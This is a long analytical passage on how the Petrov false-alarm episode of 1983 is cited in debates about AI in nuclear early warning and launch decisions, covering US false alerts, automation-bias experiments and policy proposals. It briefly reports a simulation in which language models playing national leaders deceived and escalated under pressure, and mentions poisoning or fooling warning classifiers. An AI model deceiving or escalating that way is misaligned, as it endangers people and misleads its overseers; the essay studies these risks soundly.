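Putin also called Petrov a *raketchik*, or missileman. The word appears in headlines from RIA Novosti and Zvezda, and in that of Mamrov's (2026) report for the state broadcaster's news site, *Путин, говоря об ИИ в армии, напомнил подвиг советского ракетчика Петрова*. Petrov did not serve in the missile forces, but the word can loosely describe a man who watches for missiles, so it is hardly an error. Still, a reader new to the story will probably picture someone beside a launch key.

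The same mistake can appear in a text that gets the basic facts right. Nazir and Imtiaz write in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that Petrov called army headquarters and reported a malfunction, but near the end they credit him with having "observed the nuclear taboo", the unwritten norm against using nuclear weapons. A person can observe that norm only if he is in a position to break it. The phrase has some basis, because Petrov's horror of starting a war did influence his report, but it describes a warning officer as though he had been choosing whether to use the weapons.

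Nazir and Imtiaz compare Petrov with three large language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) that played national leaders in simulated nuclear crises in an early 2026 experiment. Each model received intelligence assessments and a set of options for escalating. Nazir and Imtiaz report that all three models practised deception and escalated under pressure, and that none ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw when the pressure was acute. From this, they conclude that AI systems do not observe the taboo that Petrov observed.

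The models, though, had the leader's job of deciding how to respond to a situation described to them, whereas Petrov had to decide whether a warning was true. To compare a model with Petrov, researchers would have to give it sensor readings and a false alert and see whether it passed the alert on. The fair human comparison for the simulation is a president or a general secretary in a crisis, and human leaders have escalated crises too. The results may be a good reason to keep such models away from launch authority, but they don't show how a model would have done at Serpukhov-15.

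### A report that counts as retaliation

Other writers know that Petrov could not launch and still treat his report as if it were the launch. Nazir and Imtiaz write that a retaliatory strike would have been "almost certain" if he had passed the alert on as genuine. Mamrov writes that Petrov prevented a retaliatory strike and that he did not start the procedure for one. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) correctly state that Petrov's warning would have gone to his superiors, but they treat a Soviet counterstrike as the likely result. They also discuss the episode under the heading of automated retaliation, although Petrov's post had no automated retaliation.

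The claim that confirming the warning would have led to a launch could have been true, unlike the idea that Petrov held launch authority. If a state fired on satellite data alone and its leaders always accepted the warning officer's word, confirming a warning would be nearly the same as launching. The claim therefore depends on evidence about Soviet procedure, but writers who make it tend to offer other evidence. Nazir and Imtiaz point to the political climate of 1983. That climate makes it likely that Soviet leaders were frightened, but it is weak evidence that they would have dropped their plan to wait for explosions.

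Mamrov's wording is partly defensible, because a confirmed alarm might have led to the preliminary command. Petrov's confirmation could therefore have helped to start a procedure, but only one for preparing to retaliate.

A common mistake about Petrov's telephone call makes it easier to treat his judgment as a launch decision. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that Petrov made a risky decision not to alert his superiors. If that were so, only his silence would have stopped the false alarm from going further, and the wrong decision would have led to disaster. But if his superiors already had the alert and he rang to tell them not to believe it, he was an adviser whose opinion they would weigh along with their own. Bad advice would only have made disaster more likely. Petrov's report removed a reason for Soviet leaders to think they were under attack,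 and we can recognize that as a considerable achievement without knowing what they would have done.

### One alarm program that counts as every algorithm

Putin's main claim about machines was that "any algorithm would have classified this as an unambiguous reason" for a retaliatory strike. His only evidence was the program that raised the false alarm in 1983.

To extend the claim from that program to any algorithm, Putin would have to show that no program could contain Petrov's reasons. Some of them are easy to program. The rule "Do not confirm an attack of fewer than fifty missiles unless radars detect it too" is an algorithm, and it would have rejected the alert of September 1983. It would also have rejected a small but genuine first strike, a weakness it shares with Petrov's reasoning. The Soviet system included a similar rule at a higher level, since the "missile attack" signal normally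 required radars to confirm the satellite detection. Putin may have meant only that any algorithm that relied on the satellites would have accepted the false alert, which is true, but so would any officer who relied on them.

News reports of the speech differ over how much Putin claimed. RIA Novosti quotes him as saying that things could have gone differently with AI in Petrov's place. Lenta.ru's *Путин вспомнил о спасшем мир от ядерной войны советском офицере* (2026) similarly reports him saying that a nuclear catastrophe could have happened. According to Mamrov, he stated that no AI could have detected the error. A few lines later, Mamrov has him making a much weaker point, inviting the audience to consider whether AI could have reacted as a person did.

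Putin called the strike *otvetno-vstrechnyy*, which meant launch under attack, if Khromov remembered correctly. If Putin meant that, a satellite alert alone could never have justified the strike, and an algorithm that followed Soviet plans would have waited for explosions. But he may have been using the term more loosely to mean launch on warning.

The algorithm in Putin's remark only classifies an alert as grounds for a strike. It judges the warning, and perhaps characterizes the attack, but leaves the launch decision to someone else. RT en Español put the subheading "Un algoritmo habría contraatacado" ("An algorithm would have counterattacked") over the same remark, which has the algorithm launching the strike itself.

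The words "in his place" make it easy to miss the step from assessing a warning to launching missiles. A machine that replaced only Petrov would have told the General Staff that the attack was real, and people would then have decided what to do. It could have launched if it had also taken over the work of the General Staff and the leaders. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that an AI in control could have turned the false alarm into a nuclear war, but they do not specify what the AI would have controlled, though their heading suggests the missiles. On that reading the point is sound, because a system built to fire whenever Oko raised an alarm would have fired in response to sunlit clouds. But such a system would take over the launch decision, which was not Petrov's job.

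In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, writes that a machine in Petrov's place would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do, with no understanding of the consequences. This is more careful than Putin's version because it leaves open what the program would have contained. It also points to something that actually influenced Petrov, his fear of what a confirmed warning might lead to.

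Scharre's answer is less decisive than it sounds, however, because designers can take consequences into account even if their program does not understand them. They can require much stronger evidence for a warning that might start a nuclear war than for one that sends troops into a shelter. His worry is most convincing when something happens that the designers did not foresee, because a fixed program will keep applying a standard that no longer makes sense. It also fits the programs of 1983 better than recent ones. The language models in the simulation that Nazir and Imtiaz describe reasoned skilfully about their adversaries' psychology and escalated anyway. If that result holds up, the danger with such models is more that they may weigh consequences badly than that they cannot consider them.

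### Petrov's Law, a remedy for a different step

In *Command and Control and AI, Oh My!* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), Christopher Heatherly, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, bases a rule for military AI on the Petrov episode. He sets out a scenario, describes what machines are good at, and proposes a remedy, so readers can check whether the three are consistent.

In Heatherly's version of the night, Soviet doctrine required Petrov to relay launch reports to his superiors, but he decided on his own to tell them nothing because he knew the United States would not start a world war with such a small strike. In fact, Petrov did call them, and by his own account he was far from certain. Heatherly then imagines that the Soviet Union has put an AI platform into its early-warning system. The AI receives the same false report, concludes that it is true, and relays it to the General Staff, which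 is too remote from the system's daily work to recognize the error. The Soviet Union fires its whole arsenal, the West retaliates, and human life as we know it ends.

The AI in Heatherly's scenario only assesses the warning. Humans choose a response and order it after believing a false report. Oko's computers apparently did send the false alert to the General Staff automatically in 1983, so that part of the scenario is not hypothetical. The scenario removes the telephone call that followed, in which Petrov, who knew the system, told headquarters that it had malfunctioned.

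Heatherly considers the objection that existing safeguards would prevent a mistaken launch, with or without AI. He replies that the world has come to the brink of nuclear war on at least nine known occasions and will probably do so again. This reply is weaker than it looks because none of the nine cases ended in a launch. They are evidence that crises and false alarms keep happening, but also that the safeguards worked. They would support him if luck or one person's disobedience had been all that prevented a launch in several of them, but he does not go through them to show this.

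He then divides military leadership into control and command. Control consists of the procedures and equipment a commander uses, and it follows rules. Command is the art of leading and deciding, often amid confusion and with much information missing. To teach officer cadets the difference, he would ask them to solve some simple mathematics problems and then draw the Mona Lisa. He argues that AI will outperform people at control but that no current system can match them at command, particularly when there are large gaps in the information. His examples of control tasks for AI include searching intelligence databases, updating plans for collecting intelligence, and giving early warning. He is describing a battlefield rather than a nuclear attack, but he never suggests that nuclear warning should be different.

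If Heatherly is right about what people do better than machines, then by his own definitions warning assessment probably belongs with people. Petrov had to weigh conflicting evidence from a system he did not trust, and much of the information he needed was missing. This is much closer to drawing the Mona Lisa than to solving a mathematics problem.

His remedy, which he calls Petrov's Law, applies at a different point, the "final decision to preserve or take life". The human ability to reason, to empathize and to understand the consequences of acting or not acting must safeguard that decision. In his scenario, the General Staff and the Soviet leaders make the final decision. They are human, they can reason, and they presumably know what a nuclear war would do. The world is therefore destroyed even though the Soviet Union complies with Petrov's Law throughout.

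Heatherly's law mentions inaction and decisions to preserve life, so perhaps he meant it to protect a choice like Petrov's. But Petrov's choice was not final, and the same article recommends using AI to inform the people who make final choices. Another possible defense of the law is that leaders who simply accept a machine's report have not really decided anything. Heatherly comes close to this when he warns that people will end up "rubberstamping" the machine's percentages if superiors fail to back commanders who choose a course of action the AI rates as less likely to work. That warning describes rather well what goes wrong in his scenario, but he presents it as a final concern about using AI as a tool and includes none of it in the law. The law requires people to understand the consequences of a decision, but the generals in his scenario understood the consequences well and had no way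 to judge the evidence.

His own diagnosis suggests a better rule, one that would be more aptly named after Petrov. If the General Staff failed because it was too far from the warning system, the remedy is to keep people in the warning centre who work with the sensors every day, let them reject the machine's assessment, and make sure their doubts reach the leaders along with the alert. The Soviet Union had something close to this in 1983.

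None of this affects Heatherly's moral argument. He thinks soldiers should struggle with a decision to take life, and that a commander who leaves it to a machine escapes a responsibility that belongs to the job. That argument concerns the launch decision directly, and it would be just as strong if Oko had never raised a false alarm.

### Writers who keep the steps apart

Other writers have cited Petrov without presenting his judgment as a launch decision. *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare* (2017), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, credits him with recognizing a false alarm. It uses the incident to warn about relying on complex systems, in which errors are "not only probable, but probably inevitable". The commentary applies this warning to the AI that armed forces were bringing into intelligence, surveillance and command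 systems, though it grants that such tools can help militaries that have more data than they can process. Its conclusion concerns warning assessment and similar work, which matches the evidence from Petrov's case.

The commentary also offers a well-chosen counterfactual, replacing Petrov with an officer who simply trusted the early-warning system, where Putin replaced him with a machine. Petrov himself believed that his colleagues would have raised the alarm. If so, having a human in the role was not enough without knowledge of the system and a willingness to doubt it. CNAS mentions worldwide thermonuclear war as a possible result of the other officer's trust, which leaves out the higher command posts between an alarm and a launch. But it claims only that the outcome "could have been" very different, which few people would deny.

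Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, examine autonomy separately in nuclear command and control, in the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons, and in conventional forces. They warn that automation bias could contribute to unintended escalation. They also argue that automation, used properly, could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time in a crisis. Both points can apply while a person keeps full control of the launch, so a writer who asks only whether a person or a machine pushes the button will miss them. Scharre's co-authorship suggests that he used his question in *Army of None* to introduce the subject, not to express his whole view of it.

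Nazir and Imtiaz also separate the steps when they discuss policy. They object that the 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on human control covered only the final launch decision and ignored the systems that come before it. They favour "default-to-delay", under which NC3 systems would automatically slow down when their inputs looked anomalous, instead of passing the alert on quickly. This would address the step that failed in 1983. They describe it as the logic that Petrov applied by instinct, but Petrov gave a firm answer while he was still unsure. A system that followed their proposal would have reported to the General Staff that the alert could not yet be assessed, and would have left the question open until the radars had time to detect any real missiles.

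Keating addresses this confusion directly. He observes that nearly everyone wants a human in the loop on the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that they presumably have someone like Petrov in mind. He argues that this is not enough, because a person can base the final decision on a false assessment that AI helped produce, as happened in a 2026 incident involving a Chinese ship. His mistake about Petrov's silence does not weaken this argument. A more accurate account would have strengthened it, because Petrov was a human in the loop at the warning step, where Keating thinks the danger lies.

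### When the shorthand misleads

A conference speaker who says that Petrov refused to launch could defend it as shorthand, because a one-minute story leaves no time to explain the Soviet chain of command. People say that a technician who catches a mislabelled blood sample saved the patient's life, although a surgeon would have had to act on the label for the patient to be harmed. Nobody takes this to mean that the technician performs operations. Similarly, a listener might understand "Petrov refused to launch" to mean that he stopped a false alarm that could have led to a launch.

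A better defence of the shorthand is that the steps can merge in practice. If leaders have only minutes and little besides the warning to go on, whoever confirms it has made a large part of the decision. Petrov thought he was in roughly this position. The more a state relies on launch on warning, the more accurate the shorthand becomes, and critics who insist on the formal division of duties can overlook how little time the later steps would have.

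A third defender might argue that if a machine cannot safely judge a warning, it should certainly not decide to fire, because deciding to fire includes most of the task of judging a warning and a mistake would be irreversible. This argument connects Petrov's judgment to the rule about launch, and it is reasonable if machines cannot safely judge warnings. But anyone who believes they cannot ought to object to machines judging warnings at all, even if a human is promised the final decision.

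The shorthand does little harm when it supports a general conclusion, such as that people should be ready to doubt a machine that reports high confidence. It misleads when someone uses it to choose a rule. A government could adopt Petrov's Law, replace the officers in its warning centres with software, and claim to have applied the lesson of 1983. It also misleads people about machines, because someone who believes that any algorithm would have called for a strike has no reason to ask whether a program might have helped Petrov's crew recognize sunlight on clouds.

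Describing Petrov's judgment as a launch decision also makes a sound worry easier to dismiss. The Soviet warning system really did report an attack that was not happening, and marked the report as highly reliable. But a reader who first hears that Petrov held back the missiles, and later learns that he had no missiles and that his leaders would probably have waited, may decide that the whole story was a myth. A writer can avoid these problems by replacing "refused to launch" with "judged a warning to be false" and checking whether the conclusion still follows. CNAS's conclusion about complex systems still does, but Heatherly's law about the final decision follows only if he can show separately that the people who make that decision would have noticed the error.

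## What does the episode show about automating the assessment of warnings?

Petrov's case is most relevant to warning assessment, since that was his job. People who cite it make four claims: that a system can report high confidence and be wrong, that people bring context which sensors lack, that any algorithm would have confirmed the attack, and that a human check will catch the machine's error. One night at Serpukhov-15 is enough to prove the first claim, but the others need more evidence. Some of it comes from false alerts in the American warning system in 1979 and 1980, which official inquiries described in far more detail than anyone has published about Oko.

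### High confidence

Oko's computers gave the false launches their highest reliability rating, and American equipment could make a similar mistake. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre brought William Odom, a military aide at the White House, into a conference call. Odom reported in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that one of three West Coast radars had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The object was the decaying rocket body that Hart and Goldwater later listed among the causes of false alarms.

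The radar was tracking a real descending object, and the satellite was receiving real infrared light. The confidence rating presumably measured how closely the signal resembled a missile's, and in each case something harmless produced a close match. This makes passing the 28 or 29 checks that Petrov described weaker evidence of a missile than their number suggests. If most of them examined the same infrared picture, a reflection that passed one had a fair chance of passing the rest.

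### The American false alerts of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter that a test scenario of a mass attack had entered the live warning display. The system had automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that it was a test. But the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, who received some sensor data directly, noticed the mismatch within a minute. The officers on the conference call judged the attack spurious in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counting to NORAD's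 formal assessment that no attack was under way. By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post without him aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the usual explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's investigators were less sure. They could not reproduce the exact failure in four months of tests, and in a letter that the National Security Archive has published, NORAD's commander left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The Air Force moved software testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

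Before that site opened, test data entered the live system as real twice more, on 5 and 6 March 1980. Nobody was fooled, because the officers knew that a test was under way, which the data did not show. A general was monitoring each test, and the organizers had told every user about the second one 72 hours ahead, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980).

The alerts of that summer had a different cause. Brown described them to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). A NORAD minicomputer that turned warning data into messages for the other command posts began inserting random 2s in place of zeros. On 28 May the screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Early on 3 June it showed two missiles, then 200, and six minutes later 2,020. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen showed 200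 missiles, and soon after, 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly all landed already. NORAD's own screens, which received their data by another route, showed no missiles.

Strategic Air Command ordered its bomber crews to start their engines in less than two minutes. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. But officers at every command post decided within minutes that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater found that they did so because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different data.

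It took people much longer to end the alert than to doubt it. The last conference closed 32 minutes after the first false display, about as long as a missile takes to arrive from Russia. People also made an error. *3/6 June False Indications*, a talking paper that a Joint Staff officer wrote that month, records that the Atlantic Command incorrectly reported signs of submarine-launched missiles while the others were trying to end the alert.

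Engineers then installed a program to catch any repeat. On 6 June, the fault returned while NORAD was running the same equipment to reproduce it, and the program failed to stop it. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 missiles and the Pentagon's showed six. The crews started their engines again. NORAD immediately reported no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended after 17 minutes. Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip, but Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again.

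In November 1979 and June 1980 the sensors were right, and the false data entered later in the warning system. Officers could find the error by comparing a summary with its sources. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes them doing this in 1979 by reviewing the raw satellite data and checking with the radars. Petrov had a harder problem because the satellite itself was the source of the error, and Soviet radars could not yet have detected a real missile. Success in the American cases is therefore weak evidence that people will notice when a sensor is wrong.

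### What context is worth

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, officers were sceptical of the November 1979 alert from the start, partly because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. Bayes' rule can show how much difference this should make. The odds of an attack after the alert equal the odds before it, multiplied by the probability of such an alert in an attack divided by its probability when there is none.

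These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000, or roughly one attack in 270 years. An alert showing five missiles has a probability of 0.01 if there is an attack, because few attackers would start so small, and 0.001 if there is none. The ratio is 10, so the alert raises the chance of an attack to about 1 in 10,000. An alert showing a mass attack has a probability of 0.9 if there is an attack and 0.0001 if there is none. The ratio is 9,000, so the alert raises the chance to about 8 percent. In a crisis the starting chance might be 1 in 1,000, and the same mass alert would raise it to about 90 percent.

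| Alert | Chance of a real attack on an ordinary night | Chance of a real attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Five missiles | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| Mass attack | About 8 percent | About 90 percent |

The results depend heavily on the inputs. American screens showed false mass attacks on at least three days between November 1979 and June 1980, a far higher rate than in the example. If such alerts were ten times as common as in the example, the chance that a mass alert on an ordinary night signaled a real attack would be less than 1 percent.

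Petrov's remark that nobody starts a war with five missiles matters less on an ordinary night than people tend to think. Even if half of all attacks would begin that way, a five-missile alert would mean only a 0.5 percent chance of a real attack, because attacks are so rare. In a crisis, however, the same assumption raises the chance from 1 percent to about a third. September 1983 was a tense month, so his belief about how wars begin did matter. Petrov put the chance at 50-50. To reach that estimate using the example's figures for the alert, he would have had to start from a chance of about 1 in 11 before the siren sounded. Either he feared war a great deal, or he considered the warning system much more reliable than the example assumes.

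A second sensor can change the estimated probability of an attack again. Suppose a radar detects 99 of every 100 real mass attacks and falsely reports one on 1 night in 100. If it shows nothing when missiles should be in view, the 90 percent probability of an attack in a crisis falls to about 8 percent. This calculation holds only if the two sensors go wrong for separate reasons. On 3 June 1980, screens in Nebraska and at the Pentagon both showed missiles, but the same minicomputer had supplied the numbers, so the second screen was not independent evidence of an attack.

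People bring context that sensors lack, but that context will not always make them doubt a false alert. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarizes, argues that officials might have launched the bombers if the false alerts of 1979 and 1980 had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. His worry is justified because an attack is more likely in a crisis, so an officer who reasons well should then give an alert of a mass attack more credit, even if it is false.

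### Whether any algorithm would have confirmed the attack

A computer can do this calculation as well as a person. Using the example's figures, a program would have given Petrov's alert a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real on an ordinary night and a 1 in 100 chance in a crisis. Such a program is another counterexample to Putin's claim about "any algorithm".

After June 1980, the duty officer at US Strategic Air Command could no longer alert the bombers on just any indication of attack. *3/6 June False Indications* sets out the new rule, which required him to wait until NORAD reported medium or high confidence or until data arrived directly from the sensors. People applied the rule, but a programmer could have written it in a few lines of code, and it would have kept the crews in their barracks on 3 June.

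The starting estimate of the chance of an attack is harder to program. Someone has to decide whether the chance on a given night is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000, and there are no past nuclear missile attacks to estimate it from. Choosing the higher figure raises the calculated probability that a mass alert is real from 8 percent to 90 percent. An officer makes the same choice, usually without putting a number on it. A program makes the number visible, so others can argue about it before the alarm sounds. But if officials raise the number in a crisis, every later false alert could look real in every command post that uses the program.

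People have a clear advantage in being able to use evidence nobody thought of in advance. When the Pentagon's screen showed that 220 missiles had already landed, the officers reading it had good reason to disbelieve it. A programmer could add a check for that too, but only after thinking of it. The program installed after 3 June was supposed to catch a fault that engineers had seen only days before, but it failed to do so. GAO expected radars to go on reporting launches that had not happened, because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". Written procedures for people have the same weakness. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether any checklist could cover every scenario, and whether the officers' training gave them the right balance between following a checklist and using their judgment.

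### How often people catch the error

One success is very weak evidence of how often a human check will work. Brown told Carter that the human safeguards had worked well, and people often say the same of Petrov. But if officers in Petrov's position caught only half of all false alerts, half of such nights would still end as his did. If Petrov was right that his colleagues would have raised the alarm, the result depended on who was on duty.

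The American record is longer. None of the 147 conferences on possible threats to North America in 1979 and the first half of 1980 led to a Missile Attack Conference. When there are no failures in a series of trials, dividing three by the number of trials gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate, which here is about 2 percent. At the pace of those 18 months, a 2 percent rate would mean about two failures a year, though a failure here means only that a false alarm reaches the president. The calculation treats all 147 events as equally difficult, and most were probably easy.

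Every warning of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false, so an officer who dismissed them all without looking would have a perfect record, as would a program that only printed "false alarm". The record is therefore some evidence of how people handle false warnings, but not of whether they would recognize a true one, and a longer record of false alarms would not change that. Brown wrote that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one to be ignored. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who did well on 3 June could have coped with a real attack that began among stray data, but did not claim to know.

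Experiments can provide some evidence that history cannot, because researchers know the right answer and can make the machine wrong on purpose. They look for automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output too readily, and algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser, and how competent the adviser sounded varied. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If this holds for warning officers, a short introductory course on AI could make them worse at checking it.

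In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier public sample. Each person identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the civilians, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated.

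This is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training caused the difference. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets finished the survey. They took it in May 2025, roughly two years after the public did, so they had had much more time to learn what AI gets wrong. The cadets also had only a few bonus points at stake, while a warning officer has a great deal at stake and perhaps a few minutes to decide.

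Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. Where experts did work that resembled their own jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. This suggests that warning officers, who are experts doing their own job, may be less prone to it. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI help. They corrected the AI's mistakes less often when a correction took extra effort, or when they already viewed AI favourably. Both conditions could apply to warning officers, because checking a missile warning takes effort and the operators of a new system have often heard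 it praised.

One proposed remedy for automation bias is to have the AI withhold doubtful predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 45 clinical cases. Participants judged three cases alone and then six with AI input, and were randomly assigned to see either every prediction or only those not withheld. Withholding doubtful predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but participants missed more cases in which the condition was present. In a warning centre, the equivalent mistake would be for an officer to take a withheld assessment to mean that nothing is there. A system that returns "cannot assess", as Nazir and Imtiaz's "default-to-delay" would require, could have this side effect.

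Officers may also check warnings less carefully when the machines are better. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Oko's poor record helped Petrov to doubt it, and an officer whose system had been right for twenty years would have less reason for doubt. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a new system cuts false alarms from ten a decade to one, but the share that officers wrongly accept rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, so that the expected number of accepted false alarms stays the same.

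However, it is often reasonable to trust a better system more. In the Bayesian example, cutting false mass alerts tenfold raises the chance that a mass alert on an ordinary night is real from 8 percent to 47 percent, so an officer is right to take such an alert more seriously. Automation bias is trust beyond what the system's record supports, and it is hard to distinguish from justified trust when the record contains no real attacks.

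Historical accidents are a poor substitute for measured rates, because people can read the same accident in opposite ways. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Elsa Kania writes in *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare* that the ship's Aegis system wrongly identified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted it too much. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the airliner correctly and that the crew rejected its output. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the passengers died because the crew overruled the system, and the accident does not support the argument that people should overrule their computers more often.

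### The case for AI in early warning

Some people who worked to keep AI out of the launch decision want it in the warning system. Chris McGuire says he proposed that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decisions when he worked at the White House in 2021. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, he called the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong and said he expects AI to be hugely beneficial to early warning and detection. In the same interview, Pranay Vaddi, a former senior arms-control official at the National Security Council, said faster detection might give a president more time and information to decide whether to attack or ride out the strike.

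Automating the assessment of warnings could have large benefits. A program that recognized more signals as harmless would spare officers some of the thousands of routine conferences they once held. It might also notice a faint or unusual launch that people would miss, which matters because a human check like Petrov's begins only when an alarm sounds. Rautenbach (2022) adds in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* that a machine does not assess data in anger or fear. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green point to airliners and nuclear power plants, where automation has improved safety and reliability.

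Critics reply that almost no data exist on real attacks. Rautenbach notes that armed forces have extensive records of launches by older missiles but may need simulations for newer ones, and that nobody has records of a large nuclear attack. A system that does well in simulations can fail when reality differs from them. He also fears that such a system could learn its trainers' prejudices about an adversary and treat routine activity as preparation for an attack.

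This objection is much stronger for some tasks than for others. Warning systems have recorded many missile tests, space launches, reflections and falling rocket bodies, so engineers have plenty of data for training a program to tell a rocket motor from sunlight on a cloud. The program could also calculate in advance when the sun, a satellite and a missile field will line up. But engineers lack examples that would teach it to tell an attack from an exercise or an accident. AI therefore looks most promising for detection and for the part of warning assessment that involves checking whether a missile is really there, and much less promising for judging what a few real missiles mean.

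An enemy may also try to deceive the system. In 2019 Horowitz and his co-authors warned that specially constructed data could make a neural network misidentify its input with high confidence, and that an attacker could corrupt the data used to train it. They considered machine learning too immature to use in nuclear operations without human control. AI has become far more capable since then, and some of the critics' examples, such as image classifiers that failed on rotated pictures, come from much older systems. But an attacker still has reason to look for a way to make missiles resemble clouds, and a third party that wanted to start a war might try to make clouds resemble missiles. People are easy to deceive too, but a trick that works on one copy of a program may work on every copy at once.

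A confidence score from such a system would be hard to interpret. To check whether a score of "99 percent" is accurate, engineers would gather many cases with that score and count how often the system was right. They can do this for launches but not for nuclear attacks, so a score for "attack under way" would depend on simulations and on somebody's guess about how likely an attack was beforehand. With a large neural network, it may also be impossible to tell which feature of the data produced the score. Petrov's crew could compare the computer's conclusion with the picture from the sensors, but officers could not do this if an AI reported only a number. Designers can avoid this problem by showing officers the raw readings next to the score, and by sending them the sensors' data through a separate channel, as the American system did in 1980.

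Faster software can give commanders more time by shortening the analysis, but those who insist on two-sensor confirmation will still have to wait for the radars to detect the missiles. The time saved could be valuable where people now spend minutes sorting through data, as they did for half an hour on 3 June 1980. Saving more time would require predicting an attack before launch, which Rautenbach lists among the possible uses. That would mean acting on signs of preparation, which are much more ambiguous than a burning rocket motor.

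Rautenbach would deal with many of these risks by giving leaders more time, for example by moving away from launch on warning. His proposal does not depend on how well the AI performs, because an erroneous warning from a person or a machine is less dangerous if nobody has to act on it within minutes.

Little is publicly known about current plans to automate warning assessment. Computers have processed warning data for decades, and GAO counted 84 of them in NORAD's system in 1981, but it is unclear how much machine learning will add and at what point. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 promised new technology for "information display and data analysis" to support presidential decisions, but did not mention AI directly, according to Rautenbach. Vaddi said that how the American and Chinese militaries are integrating AI is a well-kept secret. Neither he nor McGuire named a machine-learning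 system that now assesses nuclear warnings. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether AI will only sort sensor readings for officers to examine or will also produce the confidence level that they pass to their superiors. If it produces the confidence level, an officer in Petrov's position might have very little judgment of his own to report.

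## What does the episode show about giving machines launch authority?

No machine had the power to launch Soviet missiles in September 1983, so the episode did not test automated launch, but it is evidence of the kind of alerts such a system would have to handle. Oko's false alert apparently reached the General Staff before any officer had assessed it. According to Podvig, histories of the Soviet early-warning system suggest that alarms reached the General Staff's command post with some regularity. Anyone who connected a launch program to those alarms would have to expect false ones.

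### The argument as a formula

False alarms alone do not make a case against automated launch. The argument also needs a premise about the launch decision, and a formula helps to keep the premises apart:

**Mistaken launches per year = F × (1 − C) × L**

F is the number of false alerts per year. C is the share of them that people or programs catch before the launch decision. L is the chance that a launch follows an uncaught alert.

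Suppose there is one false alert a year (F = 1) and checks catch 99 percent of them (C = 0.99). On average, one false alert per century would then reach the launch decision. A machine that fires on every warning (L = 1) would make one mistaken launch per 100 years, while a reluctant human who fires on 2 percent of warnings (L = 0.02) would make one per 5,000 years. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be about 40 percent with the machine and 1 percent with the human.

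Petrov's case is evidence about F, because the alert was false, and about C, because he caught it. It is not evidence about L, because no leader had to decide whether to fire. Yet the two results differ only because of L. The argument depends on the premise that a leader who believes a warning may still hold back, and there is almost no direct historical evidence for that. Boris Yeltsin, then Russia's president, said he had used his nuclear suitcase to confer with his commanders about the Norwegian research rocket in January 1995. Podvig found no knowledgeable, disinterested source who confirmed this, and found some evidence that Yeltsin only saw a demonstration of the suitcase the next day.

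The calculation also assumes that F and C stay the same whoever makes the launch decision. A defender of automation could argue that better software would catch more false alerts. To match the human in the example, the automated system would have to miss only one false alert in 5,000, instead of one in 100. Nobody could confirm that a system met this demanding standard by waiting for real alerts at one a year. But C might fall if automation removed the officers who now catch some of the false alerts.

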